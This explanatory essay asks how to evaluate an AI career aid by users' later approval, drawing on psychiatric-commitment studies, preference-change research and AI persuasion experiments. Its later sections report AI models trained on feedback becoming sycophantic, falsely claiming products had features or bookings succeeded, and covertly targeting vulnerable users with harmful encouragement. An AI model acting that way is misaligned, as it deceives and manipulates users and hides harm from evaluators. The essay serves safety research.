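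Other influences grow as the months pass. Nadia makes friends at the charity, arranges her life around the job and becomes attached to it. She forgets how she used to weigh the two jobs and reconstructs it from her present views, as the chronic pain patients did when they recalled the previous week. If she still opens the aid every week, she keeps thinking about what her work means to her. By the time her relief and politeness have worn off, she may be too attached to the job to judge it coolly.

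### The "thank you" theory

Psychiatrists have argued about this problem for decades. Every US state allows doctors to keep a person in hospital without consent if mental illness makes that person dangerous to themselves or others. The psychiatrist Alan Stone justified this with what he called the "thank you" theory, that patients who refuse treatment will be grateful for it once they have had it. This is a favourable case for relying on later endorsement, because the treatment is supposed to restore the judgment that the illness impaired.

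*A study of enforced treatment in relation to Stone's "thank you" theory* (Beck and Golowka, 1988) was an early test. Beck and Golowka asked 104 patients at a state hospital about their treatment and reinterviewed 60 of them at discharge. Nearly two thirds of the 60 were involuntary patients who had doubted the value of being there, and 15 of these now thought it had helped. Discharge is early for patients to feel grateful and a poor time to expect candid answers.

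*Patients' Revisions of Their Beliefs About the Need for Hospitalization* (Gardner and colleagues, 1999) reports interviews with 433 people within two days of admission to one of two American hospitals, and with 270 of them again about a month after discharge, when no law compelled them to accept treatment. Of 64 patients who had said at admission that they did not need to be in hospital, 33 (52%) now said that they had needed it. Only 9 of the 198 who had said they needed to be there changed their minds.

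Half of the patients who had at first denied needing hospital later said they had needed it, but there was little sign that patients were grateful. Their ratings of how much others had coerced them, how fairly staff had treated them and how they had felt about the admission did not change significantly. Among those who had been admitted involuntarily and had denied needing hospital, 61% still denied it. Gardner and colleagues compare the patients who changed their minds to people who emerge stronger from an ordeal but feel no gratitude to whoever forced it on them.

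The unchanged ratings also served as a check on mood, because patients who had merely cheered up would have described everything about the admission more kindly. An evaluator of an AI aid can do the same by asking questions whose answers shouldn't improve with time, such as how pushy the aid was. If those answers improve along with approval of the choice, the user's mood has probably lifted.

Gardner and colleagues could not rule out that some patients had mixed feelings all along and admitted this only when nobody was pressing them. If so, the wait removed a distortion that had affected the first answer, and the patients' beliefs changed less than it appears from the figures.

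In a later, larger study, researchers in 11 European countries recruited 2,326 involuntary patients between 2003 and 2005 and asked them, one month and three months after admission, whether their admission had been right or wrong. After one month, 55% leaned towards "right", with a range of 39% to 71% between countries. After three months, 63% did, with a range of 46% to 86%.

The rise fits the theory that patients see more clearly as they recover, but many patients also left hospital during that time. Half were still there at one month, compared with 14% at three months. In the small Swedish group, approval fell from 58% to 46%. In a linked English study, 40% of the 396 patients reached after a year thought their admission justified, whereas 54% of the English patients in the European study had approved at three months. The two samples differ, so approval may not have fallen, but an evaluator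 can't assume that it rises steadily towards the correct level.

The English patients who were more satisfied with their treatment in the first week were more likely to approve of their admission a year later. Good care might explain both answers, or patients might have kept their early opinion because they had no reason to revisit it.

Patients' later approval also varied with how they were treated. In *Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes*, a study of ten European countries, 57.7% of patients who had received forced medication approved of their admission after three months, compared with 64.6% of the others. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for other characteristics. Most of the forcibly medicated patients still approved, so approval of an admission doesn't mean that the staff handled it well.

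When English researchers asked patients to explain their answers, some who approved said they had been too ill to recognize that they needed help. Others had wanted treatment but thought a shorter stay or care at home would have been enough. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* similarly reports that many patients came to accept that hospital had been necessary but still viewed it negatively. The question "Was it right?" does not specify what the patient should compare it with. Nadia might likewise be glad she left accountancy but think a different charity would have suited her better, so the evaluator should name the alternatives when asking.

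Some clinical arguments still take patients' later gratitude into account. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* reports that many young patients later appreciate compulsory treatment, particularly if they had good relationships with their carers and clinicians. It notes that medicine does not usually accept later gratitude as justifying overriding a patient, but that some writers make an exception for anorexia because refusing treatment can be fatal.

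Approval can also be so common that it hardly distinguishes good results from bad. *Spontaneous intracerebral hemorrhage* reports whether survivors of surgery for bleeding in the brain, or relatives answering for them, approved of the operation in retrospect. Of the 58 who answered, 52 did, including 44 of the 50 answering about a patient who had left hospital with severe disability. Approval was about the same for operations from 2010 to mid-2015 (29 of 32) as for later ones (23 of 26). Many may have been comparing disability with death, which is reasonable but makes nearly any survival look acceptable. All 27 patients who answered for themselves approved, but 6 of the 31 relatives did not.

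### What happened to the patients

These interviews don't establish whether the patients would have been worse off without the admission. A recent American study examined this question using death records and criminal charges instead of patients' opinions.

*A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examines 16,630 first-time evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an emergency doctor can hold someone for up to five days. Comparing the people held with those released would be misleading, because doctors try to hold the people at greatest risk. The study instead compares people seen by stricter and more lenient doctors, since the next free doctor usually takes the next case. The researchers' 2025 summary on the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, also titled *A Danger to Self and Others*, gives a hospitalization rate of 64% for doctors near the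 lenient end and 93% for doctors near the strict end.

If 1,000 similar people see a lenient doctor and another 1,000 see a strict one, the strict doctor holds about 290 more. Any later difference between the groups should come from those 290, because the doctors would have treated everyone else the same way. So the researchers divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in hospitalization. For example, if 7.5 more people in the strict doctor's group were charged with violent crimes, that would mean being held raised a person's chance of a charge by 7.5 ÷ 290, or about 2.6 percentage points.

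The researchers' method, called an instrumental variables analysis, applies this idea to 424 doctors. It gives results only for judgment-call cases, in which some doctors would hold the person and others would not. These were about 43% of the sample. Within three months of evaluation, the estimates for them were:

| Outcome in judgment-call cases | If released | If held |
|---|---|---|
| Violent-crime charge | 3.3% | 5.9% |
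| Death by suicide or overdose | 1.1% | 2.1% |

Hospitalization appears to have increased the dangers that justified it. The researchers also found that earnings fell and that more people used homeless shelters for the first time, so losing work and housing may be part of the reason. They found no meaningful improvement in people's use of outpatient care or medication.

The psychiatrist Awais Aftab was incredulous when he first saw the results but became convinced after studying the method. In *Groundbreaking Analysis Upends Our Understanding of Psychiatric Holds* he concludes that when doctors could reasonably disagree, discharge is the better option. The writer Freddie deBoer, who has experience of inpatient care himself, rejects the findings in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*. Welle answered him in an interview, Aftab's *Q&A with Pim Welle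 on the New York Fed Staff Report*. The main points of dispute are these:

- **Whether the assignment of doctors was random.** deBoer suspects that strict doctors work at busier times or take harder cases. The researchers compared doctors only within the same hospital and shift pattern. Patients' recorded characteristics predicted whether a doctor held them, but did not predict how strict their doctor was. Unrecorded differences remain possible.
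- **Whether doctors affect patients in other ways.** A strict doctor may also talk to patients differently or refer them elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they can't test this assumption. They point out that other doctors provide the care in hospital and decide whether to seek a longer stay.
- **Whether strictness is one scale.** A doctor might be strict about suicide threats and lenient about aggression. The method requires strict doctors to hold, at least on average, the people lenient doctors would hold. Doctors' tendencies were similar across the types of patient whom the researchers compared, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.
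- **Whether the people in hospital were sicker.** deBoer notes that nearly 48% of them had a serious mental illness, compared with about 29% of those released. That would ruin a direct comparison. It does not ruin this one, which compares patients by the doctor they happened to see.
- **Whether the outcomes are too rare.** Welle replies that with too few cases the results would not have been statistically significant. That is only half an answer, because when a study has few events, the estimates that reach significance tend to be too large. The harm could be real and smaller than a doubling.

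The paper covers one county and is a preliminary report that had not been peer-reviewed when Welle gave the interview. deBoer's complaint that three months is too short also has some merit, although the rise in violent-crime charges lasted almost continuously through the six months the researchers plotted.

These findings do not directly contradict the studies of gratitude, because the patients were different. The European patients were all involuntary, and most had been in hospital before. Emanuel and colleagues studied first evaluations in one American county, and their results do not cover people whom every doctor would hold. They also did not ask patients whether they approved of being held. Welle told Aftab that he would like to survey people who have been psychiatrically hospitalized, which would allow a comparison.

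Both kinds of result could be true of the same patients. If holding 100 people causes one additional death, the other 99 can still answer a questionnaire, and most of them may sincerely approve. The person who died is missing from the follow-up, and one death would barely change an approval rate of 63% anyway. An aid that helps most users and ruins a few could likewise get high approval however long the evaluator waits, so the evaluator should count serious harms, such as debts or lost homes, separately from approval.

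### Attachment to the choice

Nadia's fondness for the charity may come partly from having chosen it. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change. In the classic experiment, people rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected one's falls.

Sharot and colleagues (2012), in *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, asked people to rate holiday destinations, make hypothetical choices between them, and rate them again immediately and two and a half to three years later. Preferences shifted straight after the choices and the shift was still there at the final rating, but only when people had made the choices themselves. An evaluator therefore can't expect attachment to wear off within any practical follow-up period. It may last even longer after a choice with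 real consequences, since someone who changes jobs, for example, has daily reasons to think well of the new one.

However, people's preferences can appear to shift when they have not changed, as Chen and Risen (2010) proved in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*. A rating is an imperfect measure of what someone likes, and a later choice gives more information about it, so sorting people by what they chose sorts them partly by what they already preferred.

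A small invented example shows how. Suppose that a job is really worth either 5 or 7 to a person, with equal probability, and that every rating is one point too high or too low, also with equal probability. Someone rates jobs A and B at 6 each. Since a 6 can come from a 5 or a 7, there are four equally likely cases:

| True value of A | True value of B | Value of the chosen job | Value of the rejected job |
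|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| **Average** | | **6.5** | **5.5** |

If the person chooses the job they really prefer, the chosen job will average 6.5 at the next rating and the rejected one 5.5. The two jobs started with equal ratings and are now a point apart, though the person's preferences haven't changed. Chen and Risen also found a gap in experiments where people chose after the second rating, too late for the choice to have influenced it.

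Sharot and colleagues report that existing preferences could not account for their result, so the proof doesn't refute it. Comparing people's own choices with choices they had not made themselves would not have been enough on its own, because a choice made by someone else doesn't reveal what the person likes.

The same problem can mislead an evaluator who compares aid users with the control group. Suppose that, when the jobs really differ, people without the aid pick the one they prefer only 75% of the time, while users always do. The later gap between chosen and rejected jobs would average 0.5 points in the control group and 1 point among users. The aid would seem to have made users more attached to their choices, when it had only helped them choose what they already wanted. Criteria recorded before the first session help to tell these two effects apart. So does a second set of ratings before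 anyone chooses, which shows how much the ratings vary without a choice.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

A delay would be most useful if the aid's influence faded faster than people became attached to their choices. There is now some evidence on how fast such influence fades, mostly from single conversations about public issues.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) studied conversations in which AI models tried to persuade UK adults on political questions. One month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has the longest follow-up. In three of its studies, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again 5 to 10 months after a conversation (median 10 months). The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The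 effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

In a fourth study, on charitable donations, neither the AI nor professional canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. So an AI can lead someone to act but have little effect on their next decision of the same kind.

The AI's effect on opinions seems to fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards. If about 60% of the remaining effect disappeared every month, only about 0.01% would be left after ten months, but about 14% was. The one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments, so this pattern is only a rough guide. It suggests that the first month of waiting removes more of the AI's influence than the next nine, and that some of it may never go away.

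Influence on broader ways of judging, which are closer to the standards Nadia uses, has faded less over the short periods that researchers have tested. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people talked to a chatbot that favoured either moral duties or the best overall consequences. After two weeks, the shift towards duty had partly faded, but people still favoured duty much more than they had at the start. The shift towards consequences had not declined significantly. The researchers take this as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. That may be too strong, since each comparison involved only about 60 people, and some may have remembered their previous answers after two weeks.

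*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that, in a study with 400 participants, reflective conversations with an AI increased intellectual humility, the readiness to accept that one might be wrong. The difference from the control group was 0.187 points on the researchers' scale, both immediately afterwards and 14 days later. Many people would welcome this change, but whether it would last ten months is unknown. If it did, an evaluator could not call it a distortion merely because it had lasted.

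These results do not show how long to wait before asking users of a career aid. Someone who changes their mind about a tax policy can easily change it back, but Nadia has resigned from her job. If the aid's influence on her fades after a year, she may see that she gave up a salary she wanted, and a late questionnaire will record her regret. But by then she may have become attached to the charity and still approve of the move, even if the aid's argument no longer persuades her. The results also come from single conversations. With weekly use, each session can renew the aid's influence.

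### Rules for timing

No single date solves these problems, and even a thirty-year wait did not make the Cambridge-Somerville men's praise good evidence. The evaluator should ask several times and plan the dates in advance. For a job change, two weeks, three months and a year would be sensible. The two-week answers will show the effect of the conversations while the conversations are still fresh. The three-month answers should, if possible, come while a user who regrets the change can still reverse it, for example during a probation period. After a year, most people will have been through an ordinary working cycle and had time to recover from the upheaval.

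*Talk2AI* (2026) combined repeated questions with repeated use. It randomly assigned people to one of four AI models and had them discuss the same topic over four weeks, because research on AI persuasion has often measured attitudes only once, after a single exchange. A career study would need a longer schedule, but it could also treat each session as a separate exposure.

Asking repeatedly can affect the answers, since someone who approved at two weeks may want to sound consistent at a year. The evaluator can randomly choose a third of participants to answer only the final questionnaire. If their ratings match those of people who answered all three, the earlier questions probably didn't affect the answers. The evaluator should also follow up everyone, not just those who complained at first. Gardner and colleagues describe an older study that reinterviewed patients chosen for their strong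 objections. Strong opinions tend to soften by the next interview, so those patients would probably have given more favourable answers even if the treatment had done nothing.

At every wave, the evaluator needs a record of how often each person has used the aid since the previous wave, taken from the app's logs if the person consents. The logs don't cover other assistants, so the questionnaire should ask about those too. But the evaluator can't conclude from this record alone that use keeps approval high, because people who are happy with the aid's advice have more reason to keep using it.

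For that, the evaluator needs a group that stops. After the three-month questionnaire, a random half of the users lose access to the aid, and everyone answers again at a year. The results might be as follows:

| | Two weeks | Three months | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 6.2 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Users who keep the aid | 8.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Users who stop at three months | 8.0 | 7.5 | 6.6 |

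In this invented example, 0.9 points of the approval at one year depend on continued use (7.5 − 6.6). The other 0.5 points of the gap with the control group (6.6 − 6.1) remain without continued use and could come from better choices, lasting changes in standards or attachment. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of a difference would be about 0.28, as in the crossed-judging example, so the 0.9 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the 0.5 might be.

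If approval falls after people stop using the aid, that doesn't prove self-ratification either, because the aid may have been helping them do their new jobs and losing it made their lives worse. The evaluator should ask everyone for facts about their work, such as pay, hours and disputes, and have them rate the same vignettes and divide their points among criteria again. If the facts stay the same but the criteria move back towards those on the original form, the aid was probably sustaining the standards behind the approval. The evaluator must also compare people by the group they were assigned to, even if they went back to the aid or switched to another, to keep the comparison random. People whose safety depends on the aid shouldn't be in this part of the study.

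The last requirement is to report how many people have dropped out by each wave, and why. The European study of involuntary patients shows how much dropout can matter. Of its 2,326 participants, 1,497 rated their admission at three months, and 63% of them approved. Approval among all participants could have been anywhere from about 41%, if everyone missing had disapproved, to about 76%, if everyone missing had approved. These figures exclude the half of eligible patients who never joined the study.

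The evaluator can also work out how unhappy the missing people would have to be to overturn a result. Suppose the control group averages 6.0 and nobody in it drops out, while 60 of 100 aid users answer and average 7.5. The gap disappears if the 40 missing users would have averaged 3.75. That is plausible if people whose new jobs failed have stopped opening the researchers' emails. If only 10 were missing and the other 90 averaged 7.5, the users would still average 6.75 even if all 10 had given a 0.

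Equal dropout in both groups helps, but different kinds of people may still have left each group. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* checked for this in three studies. Return rates were similar for people who had talked to an AI and to a human, and the AI's advantage held after reweighting the sample and under different assumptions about the missing people. An evaluator of a career aid should run the same checks, and should try to find out from public records or a relative what happened to the users who never replied.

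## What happens when an AI is trained to earn later endorsement

A developer can also train the aid on users' later ratings. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model produces responses, each response receives a score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the score is based on users' approval six months later, one way for the aid to score well is to change their standards.

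Suppose the developer of the career aid tries two styles of conversation. One helps people find better jobs, which raises their later ratings by 0.5 points. The other leaves their choices as good as before but persuades them to put meaning first, which raises their ratings by 1.3 points. The training algorithm receives only the ratings, so it reinforces the second style, and the next round of training starts from there. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or the aid planning it. An average rating of 7.5 is weaker evidence that the aid helps people after such training than before, because the training has favoured whatever produces high ratings.

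### Approval given at once

The best-known failure of this kind involved immediate approval. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user told the model they felt like both "god" and a "prophet", and it replied with enthusiastic encouragement. OpenAI noticed the problem by 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

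OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because the changes were combined, nobody outside the company can say how much of the problem came from the buttons.

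The release process then failed to catch the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' opinions. It had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to decide whether to release it, so a model that had learned to please people was likely to pass.

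In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published days after the release, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its first remedy was a promise to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't say how it would measure this. In August OpenAI said it was improving how it measured long-term usefulness. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that companies should offer at least one mode optimized for users' long-term well-being. But if a developer measures long-term satisfaction by asking users, the aid can still raise it by changing their standards.

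Researchers disagree about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from feedback training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites one study that found sycophancy in models before feedback training and another that did not find it in OpenAI's base models. It also cites evidence that human preference data used for training rewards answers that protect the user's self-image. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on Claude users' thumbs-up ratings could create bad incentives because of the kinds of conversations that receive them.

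### Approval given in hindsight

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to train on later approval without waiting for it. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, works in four steps:

1. A simulated customer asks a chatbot about some products and decides whether to buy one.
2. Another AI model, which the researchers call the world model, simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the resolution the customer needed.
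3. An evaluator who knows the outcome compares two such episodes and picks the better one.
4. Training makes the chatbot's behaviour in the preferred episode more likely.

Ordinary training on human feedback has no second step, so the evaluator has to guess how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that guess by exaggerating. Exaggeration no longer helps when the evaluator knows the outcome. This holds even if the world model makes mistakes, as long as it never sees the conversation, because then the chatbot's claims can't affect those mistakes.

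The researchers trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. The chatbot could see a table with the price and eight features of three options, but the customer could not. The researchers scored each decision on a measure they call true utility. A customer who bought nothing scored 0, and one who bought an item without the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable item divided by the price paid, so buying a $1,000 television when a suitable one cost $800 scored 0.8. In the shopping task, ordinary training raised satisfaction steadily while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned, for example, to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did.

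The researchers trained the shopping chatbots on feedback from simulated customers and evaluators, then tested them on 200 people. Each person received a requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. Everyone rated the service from 1 to 5, then rated it again after buyers learned whether the item met the requirement. Buyers could also return the item, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

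| | Ordinary feedback training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost the same immediately, but very differently a few minutes later. This is good evidence for asking people to rate a chatbot after they have seen the outcome when the danger is that it makes a false promise.

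The method does not address changed standards. In Liang and colleagues' equations, a person's utility depends on fixed preferences, and in their study the researchers told each person what to require. Suppose a chatbot persuades a customer who wanted 8K that resolution hardly matters. The customer buys a 4K television, learns that it is 4K, and gives a high rating. Researchers scoring the purchase by the original requirement would record a failure, but a developer who has only the customer's ratings would record a success. Similarly, Nadia already knows what the charity pays her, so telling her would not lower her rating of 9.

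Simulating the outcome is also much harder for a career than for a television. The world model has to predict how Nadia's priorities will change at the charity in order to predict how she will rate it after six months. If the simulated Nadia comes to love the charity, she will reward the aid for sending her there. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that outcomes with many stages need more elaborate simulation.

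In another method, from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), the model reconsiders its earlier reply in light of a real user's next message. If someone asked for a yes or no, got a paragraph and complained, training makes the wording of that paragraph less likely. This works well when the complaint is about a clear instruction. But if Nadia asks why the aid spent so long on her salary, her complaint may reflect priorities the aid gave her, and training on it would make the aid say less about pay to the next user.

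### Putting the user's preferences into the model

Researchers usually describe reinforcement learning with a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, the state of the world changes, and a fixed rule called the reward function gives the system a score. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, add the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the world, and each θ has its own reward function. The same event can therefore get different scores depending on θ, and the developer has to decide which θ's scores to use.

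In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially scores seeing the theories at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, who scores it at +100. Suppose that doing nothing scores 0 and that the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them. Showing him the theories totals −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him. If only Bob's final standards count, converting him scores higher than doing nothing after a single step. Carroll and colleagues consider ordinary feedback training similar to using his final standards, because people judge a response after reading it.

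They also prove a more general result for cases with two possible sets of standards, where one action switches the user permanently from one to the other. If the average score the system can get after the switch exceeds the best average it can get without switching, then a system that adds up scores over a long enough period does best by making the switch. Planning ahead can also help, because some influence lowers the system's own scores in the long run. Misleading headlines, for example, attract clicks today but make readers trust the website less. OpenAI's move towards long-term satisfaction should therefore reduce the kinds of influence that users come to resent, but it could encourage the kinds that they come to approve of.

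Scoring everything by the user's initial standards doesn't solve the problem either. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, who wants to be a poet but would hate being one. A system designed to serve his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and keep him at it, however miserable he was. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that a system tied closely to users' past preferences will fit them less well as they and their society change. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, several of which resemble the rules for deciding whose standards count, and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

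### A worked example

A man asks an AI aid what to do with his free evenings. He could do nothing and carry on as he is. Option A is a weekly swim with a friend, which wouldn't change his standards. Option B is an online trading forum that he doesn't expect to enjoy. It would change his standards, because its members would teach him to care about beating other traders more than almost anything else.

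| | Score by his original standards | Score by the standards that B creates |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 5 | 5 |
| Option A | 6 | 6 |
| Option B | 4 | 9 |

If the developer trains the aid on later ratings, it learns to recommend the forum, because forum members give 9 and swimmers give 6. By the man's original standards the forum rates only 4, one point worse than doing nothing, and the change in his standards adds the other 5 points. Training on his first reaction would have favoured swimming, 6 to 4. Training on the sum of an early and a late rating would favour the forum again, 13 to 12. Waiting for the outcome therefore hides the bad advice in this case, although it exposed bad advice in the shopping study.

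Carroll and colleagues propose a rule, unambiguous desirability, under which the system may take an action only if that action scores at least as high as doing nothing by every set of standards the user could come to hold. The forum fails because it scores 4 by the man's original standards, while doing nothing scores 5. Swimming passes because it scores 6 to doing nothing's 5 by both sets of standards. The system then discards any passing option that another passing option equals or beats by every set of standards and beats by at least one. That rules out doing nothing, so the aid recommends swimming.

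Suppose option B is learning the violin, and the man currently finds classical music dull. He would score the lessons at 4 today, but after a year he would love playing and score them at 9. Many people would be glad if a friend had talked them into it. The numbers are the same as for the forum, so the rule blocks the violin too. It would also have stopped an aid from steering Nadia to the charity, which she first scored at 5, against 7 for staying. Carroll and colleagues note that a different story with the same mathematics can make an influence seem desirable, so the mathematics alone can't always determine the correct objective.

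The rule can also block harmless options, because an option must pass under every set of standards the user could reach. If a third option would turn the man into someone who despises swimming and scores it at 3, swimming fails as well, even if the aid never recommends the third option. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a developer whose system has no clearly good actions available should ask whether to build it at all.

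One way to distinguish the violin case from the forum case is to ask the man beforehand what he would like to care about. He may say that he finds classical music dull and wishes he didn't. The table doesn't include such wishes, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their model can't directly represent preferences about influence. Acting on such a request seems much easier to defend than changing someone who never asked. But many people have never thought about what they would like to care about, and an aid that earns approval by changing its users could also learn to prompt them to ask for the change.

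### Models that learned to manipulate simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on user feedback teaches a model to manipulate people. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had trained to behave safely. Other AI models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down, and the researchers repeatedly trained the chatbot on those ratings.

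Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs. When a flight booking failed, it told the customer the booking had gone through. In another setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the setting so that users who tried it enjoyed it and then tended to rate the chatbot more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks so that more users would try it. This setting is the closest to training on later endorsement, because users rate the advice after acting on it, but the researchers acknowledge that it was unrealistic.

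They then made only 2% of the users in the drug-taking and similar conversations willing to reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and to encourage them, while giving everyone else proper advice, even when the descriptions didn't say these users were gullible. A study that compares group averages would probably miss this. If an aid raised the ratings of 2% of its users by 5 points, the average would rise by only 0.1. The evaluator should therefore look separately at the people whose criteria changed most and, with their consent, read their conversations.

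The safeguards only partly worked. Mixing in ordinary safety training, which made up 75% of the data in some runs, did little to reduce the harm. The researchers also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This helped in some settings, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to discourage people from travelling. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often found nothing unusual, and safety training improved the test scores even where the harm remained. When allowed to write out its reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, so an aid's stated reasons are poor evidence that its influence is benign.

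The experiment did not test whether training teaches an AI to change people's standards, because its users were simulated and the chatbot mostly exploited weaknesses they already had. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long. When the researchers tried to train over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly. Williams and colleagues point to another 2024 study in which feedback training taught models to mislead human evaluators about factual and coding questions.

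The GPT-4o episode has since shown that feedback from real users can push a widely used product towards flattery, though in a much milder form than in the simulations. Sharma and colleagues also found that in the riskier subject areas, months with more conversations tended to have higher rates of potential disempowerment. They could not tell whether users preferred such conversations or whether something else explained the pattern. Separate experiments provide evidence that AI conversations can shift people's moral judgments, but they did not train a model on later endorsement.

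### Constructive Alignment

Some researchers have proposed making later endorsement a formal requirement for AI systems. In *Constructive Alignment*, a workshop paper with no experiments, Kanwal and Tran (2026) start from Carroll and colleagues' model but do not treat influence on preferences as bad in itself. They want the system to improve the user's well-being within five limits on how it may change the user.

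One of the limits, reflective endorsement, requires the system to keep the user's dissatisfaction below a set tolerance. Dissatisfaction is high if, by the preferences the user holds at a chosen end date, T, they would prefer some readily available alternative to everything that happened between the start of the interaction and T.

By this definition the trading forum does very well. The man who joined it scores it at 9 and swimming at 6, so he has nothing to regret. If the aid does nothing, he keeps his original standards and would rather have gone swimming, 6 against 5. A strict tolerance would therefore reject doing nothing and accept the forum. The requirement is self-ratifying because it uses the user's standards after the aid has influenced them. Kanwal and Tran mention a version that would require endorsement over a period instead of at one date. If that period began before the first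 session, the man's original 4 would count against the forum, but the violin would face the same objection.

Three of the other limits don't reliably stop self-ratification:

- **Inner coherence** limits conflict between a person's short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. An aid that changes only one of these may create conflict, but a thorough conversion brings them all into line.
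- **Epistemic integrity** forbids the system to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. It would catch the false claims about televisions, but Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave moral disagreement out of it, and giving more weight to meaning than to pay is not a factual error.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty** tells the system to keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. It might lead an aid to suggest that Nadia take unpaid leave before resigning. But once the aid has made her preferences clear and firm, there is less uncertainty to trigger it.

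Only the remaining limit, bounded influence, could stop self-ratification. It caps the distance between the user's expected preferences with the aid and those under a baseline, such as minimal intervention. If Nadia would still have given meaningful work 20 points without the aid but gives it 80 with the aid, the distance is 60 points, and a cap of 20 would rule the aid out.

To check this, an evaluator needs recorded criteria and a control group, and has to look beyond averages. An aid that moved half its users 30 points towards pay and the other half 30 points towards meaning would leave the average unchanged. Kanwal and Tran's formula is meant to limit the speed of change, but it caps how far the user is from the baseline at each moment, so an aid could move the user all the way to the cap in a single session.

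Bounded influence also treats good and bad changes alike unless the developer chooses a baseline that distinguishes them. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. If the baseline is a good violin teacher, the man's new love of music adds no distance, because the teacher would have produced it too. Against a minimal-intervention baseline, the same change would count as influence. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people's existing preferences are harmful, as with addiction. They leave others to settle the baseline, the measure of distance and the caps, which they describe as partly ethical choices.

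A developer who did settle them might add the distance to the training signal as a penalty. The aid could then learn to change people in ways the questionnaire doesn't measure, much as the booking chatbot learned to discourage travel once a filter removed its false claims. It would be safer to keep the recorded criteria and vignettes out of training and use them only to decide whether to release the aid. Even then, if the developer tests fifty versions and releases the one with the best results, that version may have been chosen partly because of influence the tests missed, so the evaluator should hold back some new vignettes for a final check.
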